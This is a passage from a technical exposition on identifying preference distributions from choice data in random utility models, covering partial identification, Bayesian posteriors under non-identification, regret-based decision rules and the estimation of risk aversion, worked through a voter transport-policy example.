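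The bounds assume that the menus voters see are unrelated to their preferences. Suppose instead that voters pick which question to answer, and that half choose between a and b while the other half choose between c and d. Even if we know that only the four groups exist, there might be no suburban commuters. Everyone who answers a could be an activist, and everyone who answers d could be an incrementalist. Wang calculates bounds for such cases by treating them as a transport problem, in which people are moved from rankings to the observed combinations of menu and choice. People can go from a ranking to a combination only if someone with that ranking would make that choice from that menu. This calculation requires data on how many people faced each menu.

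### Rankings as paths through shrinking menus

The diagram used to prove Falmagne's theorem helps show when the choices do determine a unique distribution. Each ranking is a path from the full menu to the empty set. The path for abcd, for example, goes from {a, b, c, d} to {b, c, d}, {c, d}, {d} and finally the empty set. The Block–Marschak sums give the share of people who take each step.

In Fishburn's example, half of the people take each of these steps:

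| Place in the ranking | One possible step | The other possible step |
|---|---|---|
| First | a leaves {a, b, c, d} | b leaves {a, b, c, d} |
| Second | b leaves {b, c, d} | a leaves {a, c, d} |
| Third | c leaves {c, d} | d leaves {c, d} |
| Fourth | d leaves {d} | c leaves {c} |

Each of the two routes into {c, d} carries half of the people, and so does each of the two routes out. We know from the data what share of people took each route, but not how the people who arrived by one route divided between the two routes out.

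Turansick proves that only such junctions cause the problem. Call a path open if a positive share of people takes each of its steps. The preference distribution is unique exactly when no two open paths reach the same menu from different menus and later separate. The paths may share several steps before they separate, so they can meet at one menu and part at another.

An analyst who already has one distribution that fits can also check whether it is the only one by comparing its rankings. Other distributions fit if and only if two rankings with positive shares have the same options in their top k places, for some k, but order both those options and the rest differently.

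Each part needs at least two options to reorder, so the problem arises only with four or more options. It then affects every population in which all rankings have a positive share, including every logit model. The choices determine the logit's utility differences, but not the shares of the rankings. For example, if four options have equal utility, the logit gives each of the 24 rankings a probability of 1/24. A population with only 12 of those rankings, each with a share of 1/12, can produce the same choice probabilities.

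Turansick proves that choice probabilities determine which rankings are present in a population only if they also determine each ranking's share. Voting theorists often assume that voters may hold any ranking, but with four or more options, choice probabilities can never confirm that every ranking is present.

Choices are enough to identify some populations. Suppose people hold the rankings abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, the four-option version of the population whose majorities form a cycle. The paths for these rankings never meet between the full menu and the empty set, so the choices determine all four shares.

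Observing more menus doesn't necessarily help, either. Turansick shows that observing the menus on the open paths can be enough. For the four groups of voters, polls on {a, b, c, d}, {b, c, d}, {a, c, d} and {c, d} determine the choices from the other seven menus, so polling on those seven would add no information about the suburban commuters.

### How many rankings a model can allow

Analysts can restore uniqueness by ruling out some rankings in advance. With four options, the 24 rankings fall into six sets of four, according to which two options are at the top, and each set has one swap of its own. To block all six swaps, analysts must exclude at least one ranking from each set, which leaves at most 18 rankings.

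In 2025 Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, found the limit for any number of options n. An identified model can allow at most

(n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2

rankings. The formula comes from counting steps in the diagram. Each option belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ menus and can leave any of them, so there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible steps. Their shares are not independent, because as many people must leave a menu as arrive at it. This gives one equation for each of the 2ⁿ − 2 menus between the full menu and the empty set. Subtracting the equations from the steps leaves (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 independent numbers. If a model has more rankings than that, the analyst has more unknown shares than independent facts about them, and some shares can change without affecting any choice probability.

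| Options | Possible rankings | Most rankings in an identified model | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 42% |
| 6 | 720 | 130 | 18% |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 0.5% |

With nine options, an analyst has to rule out more than 99.5% of the possible rankings by assuming that nobody holds them. This assumption is hard to justify for nine unrelated items. It may be easier to justify when the options have some structure, as lotteries do under expected utility.

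A model can stay below the limit and still not be identified, as Fishburn's example with only four rankings shows. The limit applies only to models that restrict which rankings people may hold. Other models, such as the logit, allow every ranking and restrict how common each one is.

### Ruling out rankings

In the voter example, excluding any one of the four groups makes the answer unique, but the answer depends on which group is excluded. The suburban share has to be 1/4 if the analyst assumes there are no urban commuters, and 5/8 if the analyst assumes there are no activists. Both models fit the polls perfectly, so the analyst can't use the polls to choose between them.

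Chambers and Turansick propose a condition, edge decomposability, that is enough to make a list of permitted rankings identified. Every selection of rankings from the list must include one that takes a step no other ranking in the selection takes. The analyst can then work out the shares one at a time. Without urban commuters, the calculation is:

1. Incrementalists (badc) are the only voters who put b first. Since 3/8 of voters choose b from the full menu, their share is 3/8.
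2. Activists (abcd) are the only voters who put d last. Since 3/8 of voters choose c over d, their share is also 3/8.
3. Suburban commuters (abdc) make up the remaining 1/4.

We can easily build such a list by adding one ranking at a time, each with a step that no earlier ranking takes. Such lists can reach the upper limit of 18 rankings for four options and 50 for five. The condition is not necessary, though. Chambers and Turansick found eight rankings of eight options in which each step appears in two rankings, so no ranking can be peeled off first. We can still find the shares from the choices by solving simultaneous equations. For example, if we know the sums r + s, r + t and s + t, we can solve for r, s and t.

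Caradonna and Turansick show that a list of rankings is identified exactly when swaps cannot turn one collection of rankings from the list, with repeats allowed, into a different such collection.

### Putting options and people in order

Sometimes the options have a natural order, such as by cost or risk. In 2017 Jose Apesteguia, Miguel Ballester and Jay Lu used such an order to restrict preferences. Their single-crossing condition requires that we can arrange people in one line so that, for any two options, if one person prefers the option higher in that order, everyone further along the line does too.

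Suppose the policies, from most to least expensive, are a, b, d, c, and voters stand in line from the thriftiest to the freest-spending. The polls show that 3/8 of voters prefer b to a and 3/8 prefer c to d. Each group prefers the cheaper policy in its pair, so each must be the first 3/8 of the line. They are therefore the same people, with the ranking bacd, and everyone else ranks the policies abdc. The suburban share is 5/8.

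The analyst would get a different answer if c were more expensive than d. The 5/8 of voters who prefer d to c would then stand at the front of the line. The first 3/8 of the line would rank badc, the next 1/4 abdc and the last 3/8 abcd. The suburban share would fall to 1/4, its lowest possible value, although no voter's preferences had changed.

Single-crossing is a strong restriction. Each pair of options can switch only once, so there can be at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings, or 7 with four options. Some patterns of choice are inconsistent with it. For example, if people split evenly on every menu drawn from four options, all the switches would have to happen at the midpoint of the line. There would then be only two rankings, which can't produce four equally popular first choices.

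Choices can fit single-crossing perfectly even when the population violates it. Chambers and Turansick give the rankings abcdfe, abdcef and bacdef as an example that cannot satisfy single-crossing under any order of the options. Each ranking disagrees with both of the others about one pair. However the three are lined up, the preference over the middle ranking's pair would reverse twice, and single-crossing allows only one reversal. Suppose a third of the people hold each ranking. A population in which two thirds rank abcdef and one third rank badcfe satisfies single-crossing and makes the same choices on every menu. An analyst who assumed single-crossing would recover this population, which contains none of the three actual rankings. With edge decomposability, an analyst who knew the three permitted rankings would recover the right shares.

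Caradonna and Turansick's alternative, swap progressivity, also needs an order of the options. It requires that the rankings can be lined up so that, whenever two of them have the same options in their top k places, the later ranking's next option is the same or higher in the given order. If the policies are again ordered by cost, activists and incrementalists can't both be present. Activists would have to come later than incrementalists because they rank the more expensive a first. But both groups have a and b in their top two places, and incrementalists rank the more expensive d third, so incrementalists would also have to come later than activists.

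For any choices consistent with random utility, exactly one swap-progressive distribution fits. When a single-crossing distribution also fits, it is the same one, so the suburban share here is again 5/8. Unlike single-crossing, the swap-progressive assumption can fit all such choices, so none of them can show that it is wrong. It seems best to treat it as a convention for picking one distribution from the identified set, in this case the one with the largest possible suburban group.

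A different convention doesn't need any order. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* describes Elchin Suleymanov's 2024 proof that exactly one "branching-independent" distribution fits any choices consistent with random utility. This means that, among people with the same set of options in their top k places, the order of those options is unrelated to the order of the rest. The suburban share is then 5/8 × 5/8, or about 39%, which is close to the actual 37.5% only because the two tastes are almost unrelated among these voters. In Fishburn's two populations the tastes are perfectly related, but branching independence would give each of the four rankings a quarter.

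| Approach | What the analyst must assume or collect | Suburban share |
|---|---|---|
| No further restriction | Menus unrelated to preferences | 25% to 62.5% |
| Edge decomposability | No urban commuters | 25% |
| Edge decomposability | No activists | 62.5% |
| Single-crossing or swap progressivity | The order a, b, d, c | 62.5% |
| Single-crossing or swap progressivity | The order a, b, c, d | 25% |
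| Branching independence | The two tastes are unrelated | 39% |
| Linked choices | Two answers from each voter, with the same ranking behind both | 37.5% |

### Linking one person's choices

The last row of the table is the only one that uses new evidence. If the pollsters ask each voter to choose between a and b and also between c and d, they can count how many choose both a and d. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, argues that linked choices from a small number of menus can suffice when preferences are already restricted enough. Two menus are enough in the voter example because the ordinary polls have ruled out 20 of the 24 possible rankings. Without any restriction, asking each person about all six pairs would reveal their whole ranking if they answer consistently.

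Linked data can also reveal problems that separate choice probabilities hide. Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick (2021), in *Correlated Choice*, study the joint choices of two people, such as twins or spouses, or of one person in two periods. Suppose a researcher asks people one question on Monday and one on Friday. Each time the question is either "a or b?" or "c or d?", picked at random. Call a and c the first answers, and b and d the second answers. Imagine that people split evenly on every question and that their two answers are related as follows:

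| | Friday: a or b? | Friday: c or d? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: a or b? | Always both first or both second | Always both first or both second |
| Monday: c or d? | Always both first or both second | Always one first and one second |

A random utility model fits each day's choices alone, but no distribution over pairs of rankings, one for Monday and one for Friday, can produce the joint answers. The top row implies that someone who would choose a on Monday would choose a or c on Friday, depending on the question. Since they would choose a on Friday, the bottom left cell implies they would choose c on Monday. They would then choose c on both days, which contradicts the last cell. The question on one day must therefore affect the answer on the other, even though the overall split never changes. Chambers and colleagues prove that a stable split of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for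 the two choices to be free of such influence.

Even if neither answer influences the other, linking choices helps only if both answers come from the same ranking. This is plausible for voters with settled views who answer two questions in a row. It is not true of a person who draws a new ranking before every choice, as in the single-person reading of random utility, because their two answers would be statistically independent. Under either of Fishburn's distributions, this person would give each of the four combinations of answers a quarter of the time, so we couldn't tell the two distributions apart however many of their choices we recorded.

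## What a posterior means when the data cannot settle the answer

An analyst who puts a prior on preference distributions gets a posterior even when infinitely many of those distributions fit the choices equally well. With a large sample, that posterior can be narrow and look like any other, so to interpret it we need to know which of the analyst's beliefs the choices have changed.

### Which beliefs the choices can change

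Suppose that before seeing any data, the analyst considers the first of Fishburn's two populations three times as probable as the second. The two populations have the same choice probabilities on every menu, so any observed choices are equally likely under both. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both prior probabilities by the same number, and after a million choices the first population is still three times as probable.

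The same thing happens in general. Write θ for the preference distribution and φ for the choice probabilities it produces. The analyst's prior has two parts: a prior for φ, and a conditional prior p(θ | φ), which spreads probability over the preference distributions that produce a given φ. Since the likelihood depends on θ only through φ,

p(θ, φ | data) ∝ p(data | φ) p(φ) × p(θ | φ)

The data affect only the part before the multiplication sign. To get the posterior for θ alone, we average over φ:

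p(θ | data) = the average of p(θ | φ) over the posterior for φ

As choices accumulate, the posterior for φ concentrates around the true choice probabilities. The posterior for θ then approaches the conditional prior, which is what the analyst believed about θ, given those probabilities, before seeing the data. Kline and Tamer (2016) say that the identified set captures all the information in the data about θ.

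### A posterior for the suburban commuters

In the transport example, 5/8 of voters prefer rail to buses (a to b), 5/8 prefer bike lanes to a congestion charge (d to c), and suburban commuters are the voters with both preferences. If their share is s, the other three follow from the polls:

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Suburban commuters | s |
| Activists | 5/8 − s |
| Incrementalists | 5/8 − s |
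| Urban commuters | s − 1/4 |

None of these can be negative, hence the bounds of 1/4 and 5/8.

A common prior for shares that add up to one is the Dirichlet distribution. In its symmetric form, the density of any four shares is proportional to their product raised to the power α − 1, where the analyst picks α. With unlimited polling, the posterior density of s is therefore proportional to

[(5/8 − s)² × s × (s − 1/4)]^(α − 1)

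for s between 1/4 and 5/8. When α is 1, the exponent is zero and every permitted value has the same density. The posterior is uniform, with a mean of 7/16 and a central 95% credible interval from about 0.26 to 0.62. The interval is just the identified set with 2.5% trimmed from each end.

Larger values of α favour populations whose groups are similar in size. With α = 20, the analyst expects each group to make up roughly 16% to 35% of voters. Another analyst might assume that the two preferences are unrelated, as they are under branching independence, and would then get s = 25/64.

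| Prior | Posterior mean of s | Central 95% interval | Probability that suburban commuters are a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.62 | 33% |
| Dirichlet, α = 2 | 0.41 | 0.28 to 0.56 | 15% |
| Dirichlet, α = 20 | 0.40 | 0.36 to 0.45 | below 0.01% |
| Independent preferences | 0.39 | 0.39 exactly | 0 |

All four analysts have the same unlimited data and fit it perfectly. The one with α = 20 could report that suburban commuters make up 36% to 45% of the electorate, based on millions of responses. Only the prior makes this interval narrower than the range from 1/4 to 5/8, though the report would sound like a precise measurement.

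Independence removes all the uncertainty. In *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, Florens and Simoni (2021) call this kind of identification "completely artificial" in parametric models because it requires a prior that allows only one value.

An analyst could also treat independence as possible rather than certain. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) studies this compromise for surveys with missing answers, averaging the posterior that uses an identifying assumption with one that doesn't. Suppose the analyst gives independence a prior probability of one half, treats all values of the two splits as equally likely under independence, and otherwise uses the Dirichlet with α = 1. With unlimited polling, the probability of independence converges to 1/(1 + 2.25), or about 31%. It falls because the Dirichlet prior gives the observed pair of splits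 2.25 times the density that the independence prior does, even though the polls provide no information about whether the preferences are related.

### No free lunch

The standard reference on this problem is Poirier (1998), *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*. Poirier argues that a Bayesian analysis is always possible if the prior for all the parameters is proper, but that for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. An improper prior can be worse, because the posterior may be improper too.

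In the voter example, one such quantity is the position of s within its permitted range, measured from 0 at the lower bound to 1 at the upper bound. Under the Dirichlet prior with α = 1, this position is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the two splits are, so its distribution stays the same however many voters answer.

*On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models* (1997) finds that the posterior estimate of an unidentified quantity can be worse than the estimate made without data, even as the sample grows. With α = 1, the prior mean of s is 1/4 and the mean after unlimited polling is 7/16. If the true share is 1/4, which the polls allow, the prior mean was exactly right and the data moved the estimate away from it. The prior mean is closer to the truth than the posterior mean whenever the true share is below about 0.34. The analyst does learn that the share lies between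 1/4 and 5/8, but the best guess within that range may be poor.

### How to find the prior in the posterior

Analysts often check whether their data were informative by comparing the posterior with the prior. Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2011), in *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*, warn that this comparison can mislead. (DSGE models are models of whole economies, and it is often hard to tell which of their parameters are identified.) Under the Dirichlet prior with α = 1, the 95% interval for s is 0.01 to 0.71 before any polling and 0.26 to 0.62 afterwards. An analyst who saw only these intervals might conclude that the polls had measured s and that more respondents would narrow the interval further.

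The posterior for an unidentified quantity equals its prior only if the prior treats it as independent of the identified quantities and its possible values don't depend on them. Here the possible values of s clearly do depend on the splits. Koop and colleagues recommend a different comparison, based on Poirier's work:

1. Draw many values of φ from its posterior.
2. For each one, compute the conditional prior p(θ | φ), without using the data again.
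3. Average these conditional priors and compare the result with the posterior for θ.

If θ is unidentified, the two distributions match, apart from simulation error. For the suburban commuters, the average and the posterior are both uniform between the bounds. The drawback is that the analyst has to know in advance that φ is identified. This is easy when φ consists of choice probabilities, but harder in a complicated model where φ consists of other parameters.

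Koop and colleagues therefore propose a second check that doesn't require this knowledge. The analyst simulates larger and larger data sets and watches how fast the posterior narrows. When the number of voters answering each of the two questions rises from 400 to 1,600, the posterior standard deviation for the share preferring rail to buses halves, from about 0.024 to 0.012. For the suburban share, with α = 1, it stays at about 0.11.

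The most direct check is to change the prior, as the table of four priors shows. But trying a few priors can't establish how far the answer could move, since a fifth might give yet another answer.

### Reporting a range over all priors

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, solve this by considering every conditional prior. The analyst chooses one prior for φ, and its influence fades as data accumulate. The conditional prior, which Giacomini and Kitagawa call "unrevisable", can be any distribution within the identified set. The analyst reports the range of posteriors that these conditional priors produce.

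There is no need to try infinitely many priors to find that range. Consider some claim about θ and a single draw of φ from its posterior. If the whole identified set for that φ satisfies the claim, every conditional prior gives the claim a probability of one. If only part of the set satisfies it, some conditional prior puts all its probability inside that part and another puts all of it outside. So

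lowest posterior probability of the claim = P(the whole identified set satisfies it)

highest posterior probability of the claim = P(at least part of the identified set satisfies it)

where both probabilities on the right come from the posterior for φ.

Suppose only the four groups exist and 250 out of 400 voters choose a over b, while 250 out of another 400 choose d over c. Write p and q for the two population shares, with independent uniform priors. The suburban share lies between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. Drawing p and q from their posteriors gives:

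| Claim about the suburban share | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| More than a fifth of voters | 92% | nearly 100% |
| More than half | nearly 0% | nearly 100% |
| Less than two thirds | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

The first and third claims are well supported whatever we assume about how the two preferences are related. The polls can't settle the second claim, so its posterior probability depends entirely on the prior.

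The posterior mean can be anywhere from 0.25, the average lower bound, to 0.61, the average upper bound. The upper figure is below 5/8 because it is the average of the smaller of two uncertain numbers. A robust credible interval must contain the whole identified set with the stated probability, and the shortest one at 95% runs from about 0.19 to 0.65. With unlimited data, it would shrink only to the range from 1/4 to 5/8.

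Giacomini and Kitagawa also suggest measuring how much a prior contributes by how much narrower its credible interval is than the robust one. With unlimited polling, the Dirichlet prior narrows the interval by 5% with α = 1, 25% with α = 2 and 75% with α = 20, while independence narrows it by 100%.

In an application of this method to the effects of monetary policy, all the reported 90% robust intervals included zero. Economists often analyse such models with a single, supposedly non-informative prior. Under only the weaker assumptions, which restrict the direction of some effects, that prior largely determined the results.

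Another option is to report a posterior for the identified set itself, since exact choice probabilities determine the set even when they don't determine θ. Tamer and Walker (2026) do this in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* for choices that vary with continuous characteristics such as price or income. They put a flexible prior on the choice probabilities, draw from the posterior using the Pólya-Gamma method, and compute the identified set for each draw. Researchers had often sorted people into a few bins first, which can discard information and make the set wider than necessary. If the model is wrong, many draws may have an empty identified set because no parameter value could produce those choice probabilities. Tamer and Walker prove that the posterior probability of an empty set can reliably detect a wrong model as the data grow.

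### Why a credible interval can be smaller than a confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. In ordinary problems with plenty of data, credible and confidence intervals nearly coincide because the prior has little influence. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that they differ when the data determine only a set of possible values, called the identified set. In large samples, credible intervals exclude parts of the estimated identified set, while confidence intervals extend beyond its edges.

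Suppose the true suburban share is 0.255. With α = 1 and a huge poll, the credible interval starts at about 0.259 in practically every repetition of the survey, so it almost never contains the truth. A confidence interval can't routinely leave out 0.255, because its coverage has to hold for every share the polls allow. It also has to extend a little past the estimated bounds, since sampling error may have put them too close together.

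The Bayesian interval still has the correct coverage when averaged over the prior. If we drew many populations from the prior and polled each one, about 95% of the 95% credible intervals would contain the true share. The misses would be concentrated among populations whose true shares are near the edges of their identified sets. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the prior describes real beliefs about which populations are likely.

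Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the estimated identified set and the conditional prior alongside the credible interval. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, under regularity conditions, the robust interval is also a confidence interval for the whole identified set in large samples, so it avoids the disagreement between credible and confidence intervals.

### Is it legitimate to use a single prior?

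None of this is an objection to using one prior if probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, as subjectivists hold. Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", a sentence that San Martín and González (2010) call famous and that Koop and colleagues trace to a footnote. With a proper prior, the posterior still represents what the analyst should believe given everything they know, which includes more than the choices.

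This is a strong argument when the analyst has other information. Suppose a neighbouring city with similar voters asked each person both questions and found that 37% were suburban commuters. A pollster who ignored this and reported only "between 25% and 62.5%" would withhold something useful. Florens and Simoni give such prior information as one reason for keeping a parameter in a model even when the data can't identify it.

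The argument is much weaker for a prior chosen by convention. Setting α to 1/2 gives the Jeffreys prior, another common default that is supposed to have little influence on the result. But in the voter example, the formula for the posterior density then has infinite area near s = 5/8. As polling continues, the posterior slowly concentrates at that value, which implies that there are no activists or incrementalists. This happens because the Jeffreys prior gives a lot of weight to populations in which some groups are almost absent, and without those two groups the two splits would have to be equal, as they are here. An analyst who chooses a default prior for its neutrality can therefore end up, without intending it, with either a uniform distribution over the range or, eventually, a single point at its edge, depending on which default they use.

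Considering all possible priors can also misrepresent what the analyst believes. It includes a prior that assigns probability one to there being no urban commuters, which few pollsters would take seriously. Giacomini and Kitagawa take no position on whether analysts should use one prior or many. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) regard using a single prior and using all priors as extremes that often represent the researcher's knowledge poorly. They propose starting with a benchmark prior and considering others close to it.

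A simple version of this idea gives the benchmark 80% of the weight and lets the other 20% go anywhere in the identified set. With the uniform benchmark and unlimited data, the posterior mean of the suburban share then lies between 0.40 and 0.475, compared with 0.25 to 0.625 when any prior is allowed. The analyst still has to justify the 80% weight, and more polling data cannot help with that.

### Decisions that need no finer answer

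Suppose the proposed policy is worth $100 to each suburban commuter and nothing to anyone else, and the town wants to maximise the total gain in dollars. The average net gain per voter is 100s minus the cost per voter.

| Cost per voter | Net gain if s = 1/4 | Net gain if s = 5/8 | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $5 | $42.50 | Adopt |
| $42 | −$17 | $20.50 | Depends on s |
| $70 | −$45 | −$7.50 | Reject |

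At $20 or $70, the best decision is the same for every preference distribution that fits the polls. Analysts with any of the priors above would agree, and so would one who refused to choose a prior. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, points out that bounds can show that a policy does no harm even when they are wider than necessary.

Other decisions depend only on quantities that the polls do identify. If the policy benefited everyone who prefers rail to buses, the town would need to know only the combined share of activists and suburban commuters, which is exactly 5/8 of voters, and not how that share divides between the two groups. Koop and colleagues credit Marschak (1953) with the general point that identifying a combination of parameters is enough for many policy purposes.

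At a cost of $42, the decision depends on the prior. With α = 1, the expected net gain is $1.75, so the town should adopt the policy. With α = 2, it is about −$0.60, so the town should reject it. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, propose a rule for such cases that doesn't require a conditional prior. The regret of a decision is how much worse it turns out than the best available one. The largest possible regret is $17 if the town adopts the policy and $20.50 if it rejects it, so the rule favours adopting. In fact 37.5% of voters are suburban commuters, so adopting would lose $4.50 per voter. The rule limits the largest possible regret, but it can't determine whether the policy's net gain is positive.

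With limited data, the bounds are uncertain too. Christensen and colleagues average the largest regret over the posterior for φ, and show that this can work better than the more obvious method of treating the estimated bounds as exact. In the example with two polls of 400 voters and a cost of $43.50, the estimated bounds of 0.25 and 0.625 give a largest regret of $18.50 for adopting and $19 for rejecting, so the town should adopt. Averaging over the posterior gives about $18.60 and $17.60, so it should reject. The decision changes because the upper bound is the smaller of two shares, and when both shares are uncertain, the smaller one is on average lower than the estimate of either. The two methods also gave different recommendations for some groups when Christensen and colleagues applied them to job training for young people in Germany, using 14 randomised trials.

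The town can use the same calculations to decide whether to pay for a poll that asks each voter both questions. If the policy costs $20 or $70 per voter, the result couldn't change the decision, so the poll would be worth nothing. At $42, an analyst with the uniform posterior should value knowing the exact share at about $3.85 per voter.

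## Recovering attitudes to risk: where the noise enters the model

Random utility models of risky choice differ in what they treat as random. In one kind, a person has a fixed attitude to risk, and the model adds noise to the expected utility of each gamble before the person compares them. In a random-parameter model, the attitude itself varies randomly from one choice to the next, and the person picks the gamble that is better under the current attitude. The same choices can make someone look very cautious under one model and only mildly cautious under the other.

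Economists often describe attitudes to risk with the power utility function

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

where x is an amount of money and r is the degree of risk aversion. (At r = 1 the natural logarithm takes its place.) Someone with r = 0 cares only about the average payment, and higher values mean more caution. Multiplying all the prizes by the same number never changes which gamble is better.

### One frequency, two levels of risk aversion

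Someone with r = 1 is indifferent between 10 for sure and an even chance of 5 or 20, because ln 10 is halfway between ln 5 and ln 20. Anyone with a higher r prefers the sure payment.

For the additive model, suppose choices follow a logit in the utility difference multiplied by 100. At r = 2, the sure payment has a utility of −0.1 and the gamble −0.125, so the scaled difference is 2.5 and the person takes the sure payment 92% of the time. For the random-parameter model, suppose r is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of choosing the sure payment is then the probability that r exceeds 1.

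| r, or average r | Sure payment, noise added to utility | Sure payment, r drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.50 | nearly 1 |

Under the additive model, the probability of avoiding the gamble peaks at 0.98 when r is about 1.44, then falls towards a half as r increases. A person with r = 5 should be very keen to avoid the gamble, but the model predicts that they will take it almost half the time.

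Apesteguia and Ballester, in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018), warned that this problem could make risk aversion hard to identify and bias the estimates. Their 2015 working paper shows that it isn't limited to the logit or to unusual gambles. In one example, people choose between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $1 otherwise. The probability of choosing the gamble starts to rise again once r passes 0.75, an ordinary level of risk aversion.

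Suppose someone takes the sure 10 in eight choices out of ten. The additive model predicts a frequency of 80% at both r = 1.07 and r = 2.43. If every value of r from 0 to 4 has the same prior weight, the posterior has two equally high peaks, and the trough between them is about a twentieth as high. Around 89% of the probability lies on the same side of the trough as the peak at 2.43, which is much wider because the choice probability changes slowly with r there. More choices from the same menu would narrow both peaks but would not show which one is right.

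A different menu can distinguish between the two values of r. If the sure payment is 8 instead of 10, the model predicts that someone with r = 1.07 will almost never take it and someone with r = 2.43 will take it about 60% of the time. So an analyst who sees two peaks should look for a menu where the model predicts different choices at each peak.

People who always choose the safe option are harder to deal with. In the original menu, the probability of choosing the sure payment peaks at 98%, when r is 1.44, so anyone who takes it every time gets a maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.44, however cautious they are. A flat prior with no upper limit on r would again give an improper posterior, because the likelihood of ten safe choices approaches 0.5¹⁰ rather than zero as r grows.

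The theory predicts that the gap between the two models' estimates of r will be wider for more risk-averse people. Apesteguia and Ballester looked for this pattern in data from an experiment by Andersen and colleagues on 253 Danish people. When they fitted one value of r to the whole sample, they got 0.66 with additive noise and 0.75 with a random parameter. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The gap widens as predicted, but nobody knows the true values, so this comparison alone can't show which model is right.

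### The unit of utility again

The probability falls back because the utilities shrink while the noise stays the same size. When x is greater than 1 and r is large, x^(1−r) is tiny, so all the utilities approach zero. At r = 5, the utilities of the sure 10 and the gamble differ by only 0.00018.

Choices can't determine the unit of utility, so there is no natural way to convert a unit at risk aversion r = 2 into a unit at r = 5. An analyst who gives everyone the same noise unintentionally sets a conversion rate that nothing in their preferences requires.

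We can see how arbitrary it is by measuring the prizes in tens, so that the choice is between 1 for sure and an even chance of 0.5 or 2. The change of unit multiplies every utility by 10^(r−1), which differs for each r. With the same logit noise as before, the probability of choosing the sure payment now rises with r at every value of r, even though only the unit of money has changed.

If we keep the original unit but multiply the prizes by ten, the peak moves from r = 1.44 to r = 1.22. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that as the prizes grow, the peak approaches the value of r at which people are indifferent. The problem therefore gets worse at the high stakes that economists often care about most.

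### Drawing the parameter at random

A random-parameter model avoids all this because it uses only the ranking of the two gambles at each draw of r, and never compares the size of utilities across different values of r. If a higher r can only switch a preference from the riskier gamble to the safer one, then shifting the whole distribution of r upwards can only make the safer choice more common.

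One menu still isn't enough to determine the distribution. If r is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of choosing the sure 10 is Φ((m − 1)/σ), which is the same when m = 2 and σ = 1 as when m = 3 and σ = 2. A second menu, with a sure 8 and the same gamble, distinguishes these cases because a person prefers the 8 only if r exceeds 2. If someone takes the sure 10 in 84% of choices from the first menu and the sure 8 in half of choices from the second, m must be 2 and σ must be 1.

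With enough different sure payments, we don't need to assume a normal distribution. For each amount between 5 and 20, the person is indifferent at exactly one value of r, so the choice probabilities determine the entire distribution of r.

### Which choices should become safer?

In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) agree that the standard additive model is flawed, but argue that Apesteguia and Ballester's requirement for alternative models is too strict. The requirement covers every pair of gambles where people switch at most once, from the riskier gamble to the safer one, as risk aversion rises. In each such pair, the safer choice must become more common with risk aversion. Keffert and Schweizer object that, as risk aversion rises, people can keep preferring the safer gamble while caring less and less about the difference.

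In their example, two gambles have the same chance of paying only 4. Otherwise, the safer one pays 10 and the riskier one pays 9 or 12 with equal probability. With power utility, people prefer the safer gamble once their risk aversion, r, exceeds 4.91. This preference is strongest at r = 6 and then fades, because someone who is extremely risk-averse thinks almost entirely about the worst outcome, which is 4 in both gambles, and so is nearly indifferent. If people make more mistakes when their preference is weaker, the most cautious people may well choose the safer gamble less often than moderately cautious ones do.

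Keffert and Schweizer measure the strength of a preference by how much money one would have to add to every prize of the worse gamble to make it as good as the better one. They require the probability of the safer choice to rise with risk aversion only when this premium also rises. The premium always rises with risk aversion when one option is a sure payment, and with power utility it also rises for most pairs of gambles that experimenters use. The additive model therefore fails even this weaker test in the choice between 10 for sure and an even chance of 5 or 20.

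Their own model adds the noise to the premium. In that choice, the premium is 1.51 at r = 2 and 3.44 at r = 5. If the noise is standard logit noise in units of money, the probabilities of choosing the sure payment at the five values of r in the table are 0.50, 0.70, 0.82, 0.92 and 0.97. The model has the same advantage as a random parameter here, but also lets people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

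A more familiar way to express everything in money is to add noise to each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble. This works when one option is a sure payment, but often fails when both are risky and people have power utility. Keffert and Schweizer found that in 36 of the 40 pairs in the Danish experiment, the probability of choosing the safer gamble did not rise steadily with r. In one pair, an even chance of 4,500 or 50 against an even chance of 2,500 or 1,000, that probability starts to fall at r = 1.67. They also found that the model's likelihood can have several peaks when it is fitted to real choices.

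### Giving each person their own noise

Since the problem comes from giving everyone the same noise, an obvious remedy is to estimate the noise separately for each person. This seemed to help when Keffert and Schweizer estimated r for each of the Danish participants. The standard additive model's estimates fell in a narrow range when everyone shared a noise level, but mostly agreed with those from the premium model and the random-parameter model when each person had their own.

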